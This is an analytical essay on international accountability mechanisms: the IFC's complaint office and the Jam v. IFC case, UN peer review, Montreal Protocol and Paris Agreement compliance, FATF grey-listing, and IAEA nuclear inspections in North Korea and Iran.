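The IFC disputed much of this and defended its handling of the project. Its response was cleared by World Bank Group president Jim Yong Kim, to whom the CAO then reported. After criticism from NGOs, the IFC published an action plan that relied largely on further studies. When the CAO checked on progress in January 2015, it found that the IFC still had not dealt with the main problems. It called for a quick process that would involve the complainants and aim explicitly at a remedy.

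The CAO had investigated the complaint with access to the IFC's files and issued a report largely in the fishworkers' favour, but it could take the case no further. The IFC's loan contract gave it some power over the company, but nothing in the CAO's rules obliged the IFC to use that power.

### *Jam v. IFC*

In April 2015 a group of fishermen and farmers, with a village council and the fishworkers' association, sued the IFC in Washington, where it is based. The case is named after one of them, Budha Ismail Jam. Their first obstacle was a 1945 US law that gives international organisations the "same immunity" from lawsuits as foreign governments. In 1945 foreign governments generally had almost complete immunity in American courts, but since 1976 people have been able to sue them over commercial activities with a sufficient connection to the United States.

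The dispute was over whether "same" meant the same as in 1945 or the same as now. Two lower courts chose the 1945 meaning and dismissed the case. In February 2019 the Supreme Court reversed them by seven votes to one. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the law ties the two immunities together, so when one changes, the other does too. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, worrying that lawsuits would interfere with the work of organisations the United States had helped create.

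This was a major change for the law of international organisations, but it did not help the fishermen. They still had to show that their suit was based on commercial activity in the United States. They pointed to the IFC's decisions in Washington to approve the loan and to release the money without enforcing the loan's conditions. In 2020 the trial court dismissed the case again, holding that its core was the damage done by a power plant in India. The appeals court agreed in July 2021, and in April 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time.

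The litigation began nearly four years after the complaint to the CAO and lasted seven years. No court decided whether the IFC had wronged anyone, and none ordered compensation for the plaintiffs or changes to how the plant operated.

The courts were arguably right about the law, since almost every harm from a development loan happens in the borrowing country and US courts try not to become the world's courts. But organisations usually make their decisions at headquarters, so this reading leaves little of the legal exposure that the 2019 ruling seemed to create. The plaintiffs could not easily go elsewhere. The IFC also has immunities in its other member countries, and the fishworkers had sued in Washington because the CAO could not give them what they wanted.

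### How often complainants obtain a remedy

Complaint bodies tend to count requests, investigations and signed agreements. These figures are weak evidence of whether a family got its land back. A mediated agreement may provide a great deal or very little, and an investigation can find entirely in the complainants' favor and change nothing, as happened at Mundra.

*Glass Half Full?*, a 2016 study of the development banks' complaint bodies by a group of NGOs, concluded that complainants rarely obtained an adequate remedy. The NGOs support complainants, so readers might discount this a little. But a 2020 outside review, commissioned by the IFC's own board and led by Peter Woicke, a former head of the IFC, also found a gap between findings of non-compliance and remedies for the people harmed. It recommended that the IFC contribute to remedies where its own failures had contributed to the harm.

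Some reforms since then directly address what went wrong at Mundra. Under a policy that took effect in July 2021, the CAO reports to the board instead of the president. When the CAO finds that the IFC broke its rules and that harm resulted, managers can no longer just disagree with the findings. They must draw up an action plan, consult the complainants on it, and get the board's approval.

Paying for remedies has been more contentious. In 2023 the IFC consulted on a draft policy under which it would prefer to help clients provide remedies rather than fund them directly, and NGOs objected. It went further in the case of Bridge International Academies, a chain of low-cost private schools in which it had invested. The CAO found that the IFC had failed to deal with the risk of child sexual abuse at the chain's schools in Kenya, and in March 2024 the IFC's board approved a plan for the IFC itself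 to pay for a programme to support survivors. Campaigners complained that the programme offered services such as counselling but no direct compensation. Survivors were still offered much more than the fishworkers got, though the abuse of children at a school is also among the hardest harms for a lender to be seen ignoring.

### What a default can and cannot do

Copying the UN rule, so that a complaint body's remedy takes effect unless the whole board votes against it, would help with one problem at the development banks, which is that a board can leave a finding without consequences just by being divided or busy. But the UN rule works partly because of what the Ombudsperson recommends. The committee controls the list, so a name can come off after 60 days because fifteen governments failed to agree, and states only have to stop doing something. A remedy at a development bank may require someone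 to find money, rebuild a village, restore a fishery or persuade a third party, and a board's failure to agree doesn't make any of that happen.

A bank could still make some consequences automatic, using the things it does control. After an adverse finding, it might suspend further payments on the loan unless the board voted to continue, or set aside part of the interest for the people harmed. Suspension would have had little effect at Mundra, where the plant was already running when the CAO reported. It would work better if investigations were quicker and loans were paid in stages. It could also leave the people who complained worse off, for example if a government has moved a village and the bank then stops paying for the new houses. And some borrowers would find the money elsewhere, as China did.

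Making recommendations take effect by default also exposes the complaint body to more pressure. States that can't easily overturn the Ombudsperson's recommendation have more reason to try to influence it beforehand or to withhold information, and the UN as a whole can underfund the office without any government having to defend a listing. The office therefore needs protections that a purely advisory body can more easily do without, such as a secure budget and a fixed term for its head.

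## Peer review, compliance committees and public ratings

The complaint bodies at the UN and the development banks mostly act when someone complains. In peer review, states assess another state against an agreed standard, usually on a timetable, so a government has to give an account even if the people it has harmed are too frightened to ask for one. Compliance committees do similar work for a single treaty. Some international bodies also publish grades or lists so that banks, donors and voters can react. None of these reviewers can compel a government to change, and the consequences of a bad review can range from brief embarrassment to a large loss of foreign investment.

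### The Universal Periodic Review

The UN Human Rights Council, a group of 47 states elected by the General Assembly, reviews the human rights record of each UN member every four to five years. The Assembly created the Council in 2006 to replace a commission that Secretary-General Kofi Annan said had become politicised and selective. Because the reviews follow a schedule that covers every member, nobody has to propose an inquiry into China or the United States.

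In the Universal Periodic Review, each government writes a report on itself. The UN's human rights office adds two shorter documents, one based on the findings of UN bodies and the other on submissions from NGOs and others, so the government doesn't control all the evidence. The state is assessed against a broad set of standards. *The Use of International Human Rights Law in the Universal Periodic Review* (Shah and Sivakumaran) lists the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the human rights treaties the state has joined, its voluntary pledges, and the recommendations it accepted in its previous review.

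The review session lasts three and a half hours. The government has 70 minutes to present its report and answer questions, and other states share the remaining 140. Any UN member can speak. If a hundred do, each has less than 90 seconds, which is enough to read out two or three recommendations but not to pursue an evasive answer.

Three states drawn by lot prepare a record of the session, but they don't judge the government's answers. The record lists each recommendation under the name of the state that made it. The government then says which recommendations it supports and which it "notes", a polite way of refusing them. A few months later the Council adopts the outcome, and at the next review other states can ask what the government has done about the recommendations it supported.

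Reporting is therefore fairly strong and questioning fairly weak. Judgement is weaker still, because the Council never rules on whether the government has violated anyone's rights. The government receives a long list of separate opinions, some of which may contradict one another. If it ignores them, the main consequence is that it will hear them again a few years later.

UPR Info, an NGO in Geneva, found in 2014 that, about halfway to their next review, governments had taken at least some action on 48 per cent of the recommendations. But the figure relies partly on governments' own accounts, and "some action" may mean a draft bill or a new committee. As with shallow treaties, governments may also have accepted only what they already planned to do.

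The Council drew lots to decide when each state would be reviewed, so states with early dates shouldn't differ systematically from those still waiting. Comparing the two groups gives a fairer test of the review's effect, and indicates that it led governments to grant more amnesties to political opponents. This matters a great deal to the people released, though a government can grant an amnesty and still keep the law it used to jail them.

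Reviewers also have relationships to protect. Terman and Voeten (2018) found that states tend to review their strategic partners less harshly. When they do criticise a partner, that partner accepts their recommendations more often than substantially identical ones from states with weaker ties.

The bias also depends on the subject. In *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime*, Terman and Byun (2021) found that states tend to press their adversaries on sensitive issues, those that threaten a government's power and legitimacy, and to raise safer topics with friends. For example, a rival might ask about the torture of dissidents, while an ally asks about school attendance. The ally is less likely to bring up torture, even though the government is more likely to listen to an ally on the subject.

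Independent experts have less reason to be tactful. Each of the UN's main human rights treaties has a committee of experts, called a treaty body, that questions the governments that have joined the treaty. Carraro (2019), in *Promoting Compliance with Human Rights*, compares how well people think these committees and the Universal Periodic Review meet four goals: pressuring states, helping them learn, giving an accurate picture of their performance, and making feasible recommendations. These goals can conflict. An expert report may describe a country's prisons accurately but fail to persuade an interior minister who would have listened to an ally.

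The review's strongest claim to authority is that every state takes part, which is no longer quite true. Israel missed its session in January 2013, though it attended a rescheduled one that October. The United States missed its session in November 2025. Lane (2026) distinguishes non-cooperation from withdrawal and argues that universality has broken down in several cases and that claims about the review's success need qualifying. The Council can express regret and set a new date, but it cannot make a government attend.

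### The Montreal Protocol and the return of CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires countries to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Some countries have struggled to meet its limits, and the treaty gives its members more ways to respond than most environmental agreements do.

Each member reports every year how much of each chemical it has produced, imported and exported. The treaty's secretariat compares these figures with the limits. If a figure is too high or missing, the case goes to the Implementation Committee, made up of ten member states. Another member can also bring a case, and a government can report itself. The committee asks for an explanation and usually works out a plan with dated targets. All the members then decide on a response, by vote or, more often, by consensus. They can offer help, issue a caution, or suspend some of the country's rights under the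 treaty, including rights to trade in the chemicals.

The offer of help is credible because richer members pay into a Multilateral Fund, which covers developing countries' agreed extra costs of giving up the chemicals. The treaty also bars members from trading in the chemicals with non-members. This form of outcasting gave countries that relied on imports a strong reason to join.

Russia tested the system in 1995, when it admitted that it could not stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the 1996 deadline. The other members supported international funding for a phase-out but also restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals. Russia objected to the restrictions but took the money, and it ended production in late 2000.

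That procedure worked because Russia admitted its non-compliance, but it could do little about production that nobody reported. CFC-11 was once widely used in refrigerators and insulating foam, and governments had reported almost no new production since 2006. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues published air measurements showing that atmospheric levels of the gas were falling more slowly than expected. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or roughly a quarter, since 2012. Leaks from old buildings and refrigerators were unlikely to explain a rise that large, so someone was probably making CFC-11 again.

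Journalists and an NGO, the Environmental Investigation Agency, soon found foam manufacturers in China that were using CFC-11. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government inspected the industry, closed some illegal production sites and prosecuted offenders. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to around their average level in 2008–2012.

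The treaty's members never declared China in breach, and their decisions on the emissions didn't name it. Even so, emissions fell so soon after the exposure that coincidence is unlikely. The Chinese government could correct the problem fairly easily, since legal substitutes for CFC-11 existed and many of the offenders were small private firms. It also had a reason to protect its reputation within the treaty, whose fund had given China more money than it had given any other country. The government might have behaved differently if the illegal plants had belonged to a ministry or made something it considered vital.

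The Chayes and Chayes view of compliance fits this case fairly well, because the Chinese government seems to have failed to police its industry rather than decided to cheat. But help alone was not enough. China had already received money to phase out CFCs, and the new production was exposed only by outside evidence. That evidence came more than five years after emissions began to rise, and it existed only because the gas drifts across borders. The Protocol has no inspectors of its own, unlike the main nuclear agreements. Scientists could not locate the source of the rest of the increase, partly because large areas of the world are too far from any monitoring station.

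### The Paris Agreement's committee and the 2025 climate opinion

The Paris Agreement of 2015 deals with a problem that reaches much further into national economies, and its compliance committee has much less power. Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and Dahl (2025), in *Options for Strengthening Accountability Mechanisms in Global Environmental Governance*, point out that the binding duties in the main environmental treaties mostly concern plans and reports. Governments largely decide how ambitious their plans are and how well they carry them out. Article 15 of the Paris Agreement sets up the committee and requires it to be "transparent, non-adversarial and non-punitive".

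| | Montreal Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Keep production and use of listed chemicals within fixed limits | Prepare a climate target, pursue measures to achieve it and report progress |
| Committee | Ten member states | Twelve elected experts |
| Who can start a case | The country concerned, another member or the secretariat | The country concerned or, on certain matters, the committee |
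| What it mainly examines | Whether a country has exceeded its limits | Whether a country has submitted the required documents |
| Financial help | A dedicated fund pays agreed extra costs | The committee can help a country approach funders |
| Harshest response | The members suspend treaty rights, including trade | The committee publishes a finding that a duty such as reporting was not met |

Up to 2026, the committee pursued missing documents by asking governments why they were late and what help they needed. It never ruled that a target was too weak, because it has no authority to do so. When new targets fell due in February 2025, fewer than 20 of the 195 parties met the deadline. Well over 100 had submitted targets by the end of the year, and the latecomers faced no penalty. The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it was leaving the agreement, and it left a year later.

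Governments had reasons for choosing such a mild system. Under the earlier Kyoto Protocol, an enforcement branch could require a country that missed its target to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 per cent. Canada's emissions were far above its target, and it announced its withdrawal in December 2011, before the branch could penalise it. If a country can escape a sanction by leaving, the sanction may simply reduce membership. The Montreal Protocol is less exposed to this problem because a country that leaves loses access to trade in the chemicals it controls.

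The Paris Agreement also has a global stocktake, which assesses its members' collective progress. The first, in 2023, concluded that the world needed significantly greater cuts in emissions to meet the agreement's temperature goal. It didn't assign these cuts to particular governments, so each could endorse the conclusion without admitting its own failure. Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and Dahl suggest that an independent scientific council could propose how to divide the remaining carbon budget, the amount the world can still emit without exceeding its temperature goal. Each government would then be accountable for a specific figure, though it would probably also have a reason to dispute the formula.

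In July 2025 the International Court of Justice went further than the committee can, in an advisory opinion requested by the General Assembly. The judges unanimously held that governments have only limited freedom to set their targets. A target must represent a country's highest possible ambition and be capable of contributing adequately to limiting warming to 1.5°C. States also have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate under customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind them whether or not they have joined a treaty. That duty includes regulating private companies and still applies to a country that leaves the Paris Agreement.

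The court also found that the ordinary rules on state responsibility still apply even though the committee exists. A state that breaches its climate obligations must stop, and it may owe compensation if an injured state can show a sufficiently direct link between the breach and the damage.

This provides a standard for judging a country's conduct, which the committee lacks. But the opinion is not binding and does not identify any country in breach. An island state that wanted compensation from a large emitter would still need a court with jurisdiction over that emitter. The opinion may have more effect in national courts, where citizens can sue their own government and judges can order it to act, though that depends on how each country's courts treat international law.

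### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards for fighting money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7, a group of large industrial democracies, created it in 1989. It has about 40 members, including nearly all the largest economies. Most other countries have joined regional bodies and so promised to follow its standards, although they had little part in writing them. The standards are not legally binding.

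The main tool of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is mutual evaluation, a form of peer review. A team of experts from other governments and international organisations studies a country's laws, visits the country to see how well they work, and drafts a report. FATF members discuss the draft and publish ratings. A country with too many failing ratings becomes eligible for listing but first has time to improve. If it makes too little progress, the FATF puts it on a public grey list and monitors it while it carries out an agreed plan. A separate blacklist covers countries that the FATF considers higher-risk. By late 2020, the FATF had called for countermeasures against only two countries, Iran and North Korea (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020, *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*).

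Grey-listing carries no formal penalty, but banks may penalize listed countries anyway. Julia Morse (2019) calls this market enforcement in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*. National regulators require banks to check risky customers more closely and fine banks that fail to do so. Standard Chartered, for example, had to pay $1.1 billion over money laundering and sanctions breaches. Banks therefore need to estimate risk, and they can easily add the FATF's list to their models. They may then delay payments to and from a listed country, charge more, or close accounts. This hurts local banks and businesses, which press their government to pass the laws needed to get the country off the list.

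In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, Morse described how this worked in the Philippines. Foreign bank lending changed little when the country first went on the grey list, but fell sharply once the FATF threatened it with a worse listing. Sending money home also became more expensive for Filipinos abroad. The companies that handle these transfers became important advocates of reform, because the country depends on the income.

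In the same talk, Morse said that listed countries were eight times more likely than others to adopt strong laws against terrorist financing. About 20 countries had such laws in 2009, and more than 100 did by 2015. Almost all listed countries had one within five years of being listed, while an unlisted country had about a 25 per cent chance of adopting one over a similar period. Germany and Brazil, which were never listed, moved more slowly than some listed countries.

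The list very probably led many governments to pass these laws, since they had done little beforehand and had to pass them to get off it. It is much less certain that the laws reduced crime. Morse said that countries with comprehensive laws later suffered fewer and less serious terrorist attacks, but acknowledged that their governments may have been taking other precautions too. There are hardly any good data on money laundering.

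### What grey-listing costs

If banks and investors enforce the FATF's standards, less money should flow into listed countries. But researchers have obtained very different results.

| Study | What it compares | Estimated effect of listing |
|---|---|---|
| Morse | Foreign bank lending, 2010–2015, with 10 listed countries | A fall of about 15 per cent |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance | The same measure and period, with 47 listed countries | No significant effect |
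| Kida and Paetzold | All capital inflows, 2000–2017, with 28 listed countries | A fall equal to 7.6 per cent of GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Bank and capital inflows, from several datasets | A fall equal to 1.3–2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP |

Countries on the list tend to have other problems that put investors off. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, tried to separate the effect of these problems from the effect of the list. They started with 2,842 variables that might matter, including exchange rates, US interest rates and combinations of such factors. That is too many for an ordinary regression, so they used lasso, a machine learning technique that discards variables that add little to a prediction.

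They applied it twice, first to find the variables that best predicted capital inflows and then to find those that best predicted listing. They then estimated the effect of listing, controlling for every variable that either search picked. The second search is useful because a variable that predicts inflows only weakly can still distort the result if it is closely tied to listing.

The main estimate covers 81 countries, most of them emerging or developing economies. Listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4.6 to 10.5. Foreign direct investment, such as money for a new factory, fell by 3.0 per cent of GDP, and purchases of shares and bonds fell by 2.9 per cent. These figures are shares of the same quarter's GDP, so the annual loss depends on how long the fall lasts. A simpler analysis of the same period found that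 inflows fell around the time of listing and then recovered.

The estimate is less certain than the statistics alone suggest. It counts the three quarters on each side of the announcement as part of the event. When Kida and Paetzold used one quarter on each side instead, the estimated fall was 4.8 per cent of GDP, and when they used four, the fall was 8.2 per cent. Listing events also made up only about 0.7 per cent of their data, although the result held up when they rebalanced the sample in several ways.

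Case-Ruchala and Nance found a more serious problem in Morse's calculation. It dropped every observation with a missing value for any control variable, which left 656 of 3,288 observations and 10 of 47 listed countries. When they removed the controls, they still found a fall in that small sample, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once they restored the missing countries. They found no significant effect on portfolio investment either. A regression without controls cannot show what listing causes, but theirs does show that Morse's result depended heavily on which countries remained in the sample.

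The most recent of the four estimates is smaller than the IMF paper's. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a working paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from the effect of what investors had already learned during the evaluation. They used a method similar to Kida and Paetzold's and also looked for a sudden change at the date of publication. They found that inflows dropped by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. This difference in aim probably explains part of the gap between the two papers, because the larger figure includes investors who left when a bad evaluation became known, and the smaller one may not.

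A loss of one to three per cent of quarterly GDP seems a more cautious estimate of the list's own effect than 7.6 per cent, though some types of investment may not react at all. Banks have other sources of information, including companies that sell detailed data on individual clients. The list could still influence governments even if the real losses are small, because a finance minister who expects investors to leave has reason to act before finding out whether they will.

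### Who pays for a listing

Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and that only 40 to 70 per cent of it reversed after a country came off the list. A bank that has closed its links with a small country has to pay to rebuild them, and may not earn enough from the business to justify doing so.

Morse said that some Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks now have only one, which can charge more. Vanuatu and Nauru lost all their international banking links for a time. Banks have withdrawn partly because of money laundering rules, and partly because of stricter capital requirements and other costs. But people who depend on money from relatives abroad suffer whatever the reason, and most of them have no influence over their country's financial laws.

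The standards also require extensive laws in countries that may have little financial crime. Morse said Fiji, for example, might reasonably question why it needs them. The United States, by contrast, has such a large financial system that even a small proportion of criminal money would be a huge sum, and Morse noted that gaps in its laws on trusts and property had allowed people to hide wealth there. A bank can stop doing business with Vanuatu and lose little, but no international bank could do the same with the United States.

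Nobody controls the penalty that follows a listing by the FATF either. WTO retaliation has a limit and can stop once the losing country complies, but the FATF can only remove a country from its list, not order banks to return. Morse pointed to a similar problem in Iran, where many companies remained unwilling to do business after governments relaxed sanctions. If correcting a fault does not bring the money back, governments have less reason to correct it.

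### When shaming and ratings work

In 2015 Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons studied the annual US report that grades countries on their efforts against human trafficking. Countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them, and also when the United States put them on a watch list. Kelley and Simmons attribute this to social pressure from grades that are easy to compare. Shame may not explain the whole effect, because the United States can also withhold some aid from countries with the lowest grade, and a government that expects no financial loss can treat criticism as harmless.

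Emilie Hafner-Burton's 2008 study of 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 reached a bleaker conclusion. Governments that the UN, NGOs or the news media had singled out for abuses often improved political rights afterwards, for example by holding elections. But they rarely reduced killings, torture and disappearances, and sometimes committed more of them. Hafner-Burton suggests that some leaders cannot control the police and soldiers responsible, while others hold elections to satisfy their critics and then use violence to win them.

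Critics tend to single out governments whose conduct is getting worse, so some of the later abuses might have happened without the criticism. But the two studies' different results are also fairly easy to explain by the conduct they measured. Kelley and Simmons measured whether governments passed a law, which most can do without endangering their hold on power. A government that tortures its opponents may be doing so to stay in power, and bad press abroad matters little by comparison.

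The effect of criticism also depends on who makes it. According to UCLA's description of Rochelle Terman's book *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, friends and allies are the most effective critics but can be reluctant to impose real consequences; adversaries are quick to condemn abuses but often provoke a counterproductive response. A leader can more easily tell voters that criticism is an attack on the nation when it comes from a rival than when it comes from an ally. Terman regards this politics as essential to how human rights pressure works, so trying to remove it might reduce reviewers' influence as well as their bias.

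States can put pressure on an international organisation that rates them, even though its ratings may look more neutral than a single government's. They have more reason to interfere when a rating matters more to them. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company, and many governments changed their laws to climb the ranking. In 2021 the Bank abolished the report after an investigation found that staff had altered data in ways that favoured particular countries, including China.

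### When reporting becomes a ritual

Critics of these systems fear that governments learn to treat the process as a formality. Hilary Charlesworth and Emma Larking made this argument about the Universal Periodic Review in 2014, warning that states could take part enthusiastically while losing sight of the rights it was meant to protect. A government can send a large delegation and support most of the recommendations but change very little.

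Environmental governance has the same difficulty. Brown and Scobie's research review, *Accountability in the Governance of Global Change*, found widespread reports of practices that look like accountability but give people little real power to monitor or change anything. Checking performance can also distract officials from the environmental problem. Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and Dahl report that the world did not fully achieve any of the twenty biodiversity targets for 2020, and that only 23 per cent of national targets were well aligned with the global ones. Governments replaced the global targets with new ones and again promised that review would be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive".

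Penalties don't necessarily prevent superficial compliance. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that grey-listing can trap developing countries in cycles of it while imposing economic costs. If a government under pressure can get off the list by passing a law, it will pass one, even if it lacks the investigators and judges to apply it.

Even routine reporting can be useful. Officials who have to write about prisons every few years must at least collect some figures, and local activists can quote the government's promises back to it. Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and Dahl think that mild reviews could achieve more if neighbouring countries used them to learn from one another and if reviewers looked at results as well as procedures. But they think treaty reviews alone are highly unlikely to influence governments that care mainly about their own power.

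Looking at results helps only if the reviewer has some way to check them. China's reports on CFC-11 looked fine until scientists measured the air. Human rights reviewers can similarly check a government's claims against testimony from NGOs and victims, though a government can imprison witnesses. Reviewers of AI companies may have to rely on tests that the companies run themselves. The FATF began a new round of evaluations in late 2025 that puts more weight on whether laws work in practice. Its president told Morse that the FATF wanted to focus more on how much criminal money countries recover. The amount recovered is harder to fake than a new law, but the FATF still gets most of its figures from the governments it is evaluating.

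## International inspection when the verdict cannot be enforced

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which reports to the United Nations, also starts from figures that governments supply, but it can send inspectors to check them by weighing the uranium. It does most of its inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty accepts five nuclear powers, the same five countries that are permanent members of the UN Security Council. All other parties to the treaty promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards, the IAEA's checks that nobody is diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to bombs. The agency can establish that a government has broken these rules, but it cannot force the government to stop.

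### From a declaration to the Security Council

A government begins by declaring all its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. Inspectors compare the declared design with the building, since an extra pipe could be used to remove material unseen.

Each plant then keeps accounts of its nuclear material. If it starts the year with 100 kg of uranium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If inspectors find only 88 kg, the other 2 kg might be stuck in the pipes, someone might have taken it, or the scales might be slightly off.

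Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor containers between visits. A seal lets them tell whether somebody has opened a container, though it won't keep anyone out. If the seal is intact, they usually don't need to measure the contents again. During an inspection they count containers and weigh or sample some of the contents. Suppose a store holds 100 identical containers, and a government would have to empty five of them to get enough for a bomb. If it did, inspectors who opened 37 at random would have a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one empty container.

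These checks apply only to what the government has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement. States that join must declare related activities, such as making centrifuge parts, and let inspectors into places with no declared material, usually at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can take swabs there to look for microscopic uranium particles, which are very hard to clean away. Iran applied the protocol for two periods, the second of which ended in February 2021.

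When the International Atomic Energy Agency finds a discrepancy, it asks the government to explain. The Director General reports unresolved problems to the Board of Governors, whose 35 member states can vote to find a country in non-compliance. The Board must then report the country to the Security Council and the General Assembly. It can also cut off the agency's technical help, but the Council or individual governments decide on harsher measures. Technical staff therefore establish the facts, but governments decide whether a country is in non-compliance and how to respond, and they may have an ally to protect.

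### How much goes missing, and how soon anyone notices

The agency aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of material within a set time. A significant quantity is roughly what a state would need for one bomb, allowing for some waste, though critics have long argued that a skilled state could build one with much less. The time limit depends on how long the state would need to turn the material into bomb parts.

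| Material | Significant quantity | Time allowed for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium still in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Uranium-235, the form of uranium that bombs need, makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium. Enrichment raises the share, to about 90 per cent for weapons. *Standoff with Iran over inspections cannot go on forever, IAEA chief says* (Graham and Murphy, 2026) reports the agency's estimate that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent in June 2025. If all of it was at 60 per cent, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Hence the common statement that Iran had enough for ten bombs, although it would have had to enrich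 the material further. One significant quantity was about 42 kg of the stock, and the agency's goal was to notice within a month if that much disappeared.

Accounting works less well at large plants that handle material as liquid or powder. Suppose a plant extracts 800 kg of plutonium a year from spent fuel, and its annual balance has a standard error of 1 per cent, or 8 kg, which is as large as a significant quantity. To avoid accusing an honest plant more than 5 per cent of the time, inspectors would have to ignore any shortfall below about 13 kg. They would then have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg, and the chance would not reach 95 per cent until about 26 kg was taken. The agency therefore needs cameras and frequent checks as well as the annual balance. Still, nuclear material is easier to track than an AI model, which someone can copy without anything going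 missing.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, once, in 1990. But plutonium slowly turns into other elements, so chemists can estimate when it was separated, and the agency's samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over several years. American satellite photographs also showed two places that looked like hidden waste stores. The agency demanded access to them in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

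The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April 1993 and reported it to the Security Council, which called on it to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June. Its October 1994 deal with the United States achieved more than the Council had. North Korea froze its reactor and its plutonium plant at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed at the site to monitor the freeze and about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for several bombs.

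The freeze lasted eight years. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil shipments stopped. That December North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and it tested its first bomb in October 2006.

The inspections succeeded at detection. Inspectors caught a false declaration within a year of arriving, and everyone knew at once when North Korea broke the seals, which gave other governments almost four years' warning before the first test. They spent much of that time in talks, and the Security Council imposed sanctions only after the test. Attacking Yongbyon was never attractive, because North Korean artillery can hit Seoul and China did not want its neighbour to collapse.

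Inspectors returned for a time, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009, and the agency now relies mainly on satellite images, according to Arab News' *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026). In April 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, put the country's arsenal at a few dozen warheads, according to The Straits Times' *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity*. In November he told the Board that North Korea had finished the outside of another extension to an enrichment plant at Yongbyon. Satellite images of such a plant's roof cannot show how much uranium it produces.

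### Iran up to the finding of June 2025

The Board first found Iran in non-compliance in 2005, after the discovery of nuclear work that Iran had hidden for years. It reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions when it refused. Under a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on enrichment and much closer inspection, and the Council lifted most of the sanctions. The United States abandoned the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the next year.

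Inspectors had found uranium particles at places that Iran had never declared. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA Board's resolution of 12 June 2025, records that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three sites, which the agency linked to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. It also records that Iran had cleaned up locations before inspectors could examine them and had given explanations that the agency did not find credible. The Board found Iran in non-compliance. It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had kept all its nuclear material out of weapons, but it did not find that Iran was building one.

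Nineteen of the IAEA Board's 35 members voted for the resolution, and Iran responded by announcing that it would enrich more uranium, according to Asia Business Daily's *IAEA Adopts Resolution on Iran's Failure to Fulfill Nuclear Inspection Obligations*. The Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council, although ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) points out that the agency's statute says the Board "shall" report non-compliance. The Board supported the talks then under way between Iran and the United States, and the delay left room for them.

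### After the bombing

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Graham and Murphy report that by January 2026 inspectors had visited all 13 declared sites that were not bombed, but none of the three main sites that were.

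In September 2025, Iran agreed on a way to resume inspections. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, reports that Iran cancelled the agreement after the Board passed another critical resolution that November. When inspectors need a state's permission to enter, each verdict against that state may reduce their access. But a Board that never criticised anyone would also give governments little reason to cooperate. Grossi told Reuters in January that he was exercising "diplomatic prudence", but warned that it could not last indefinitely.

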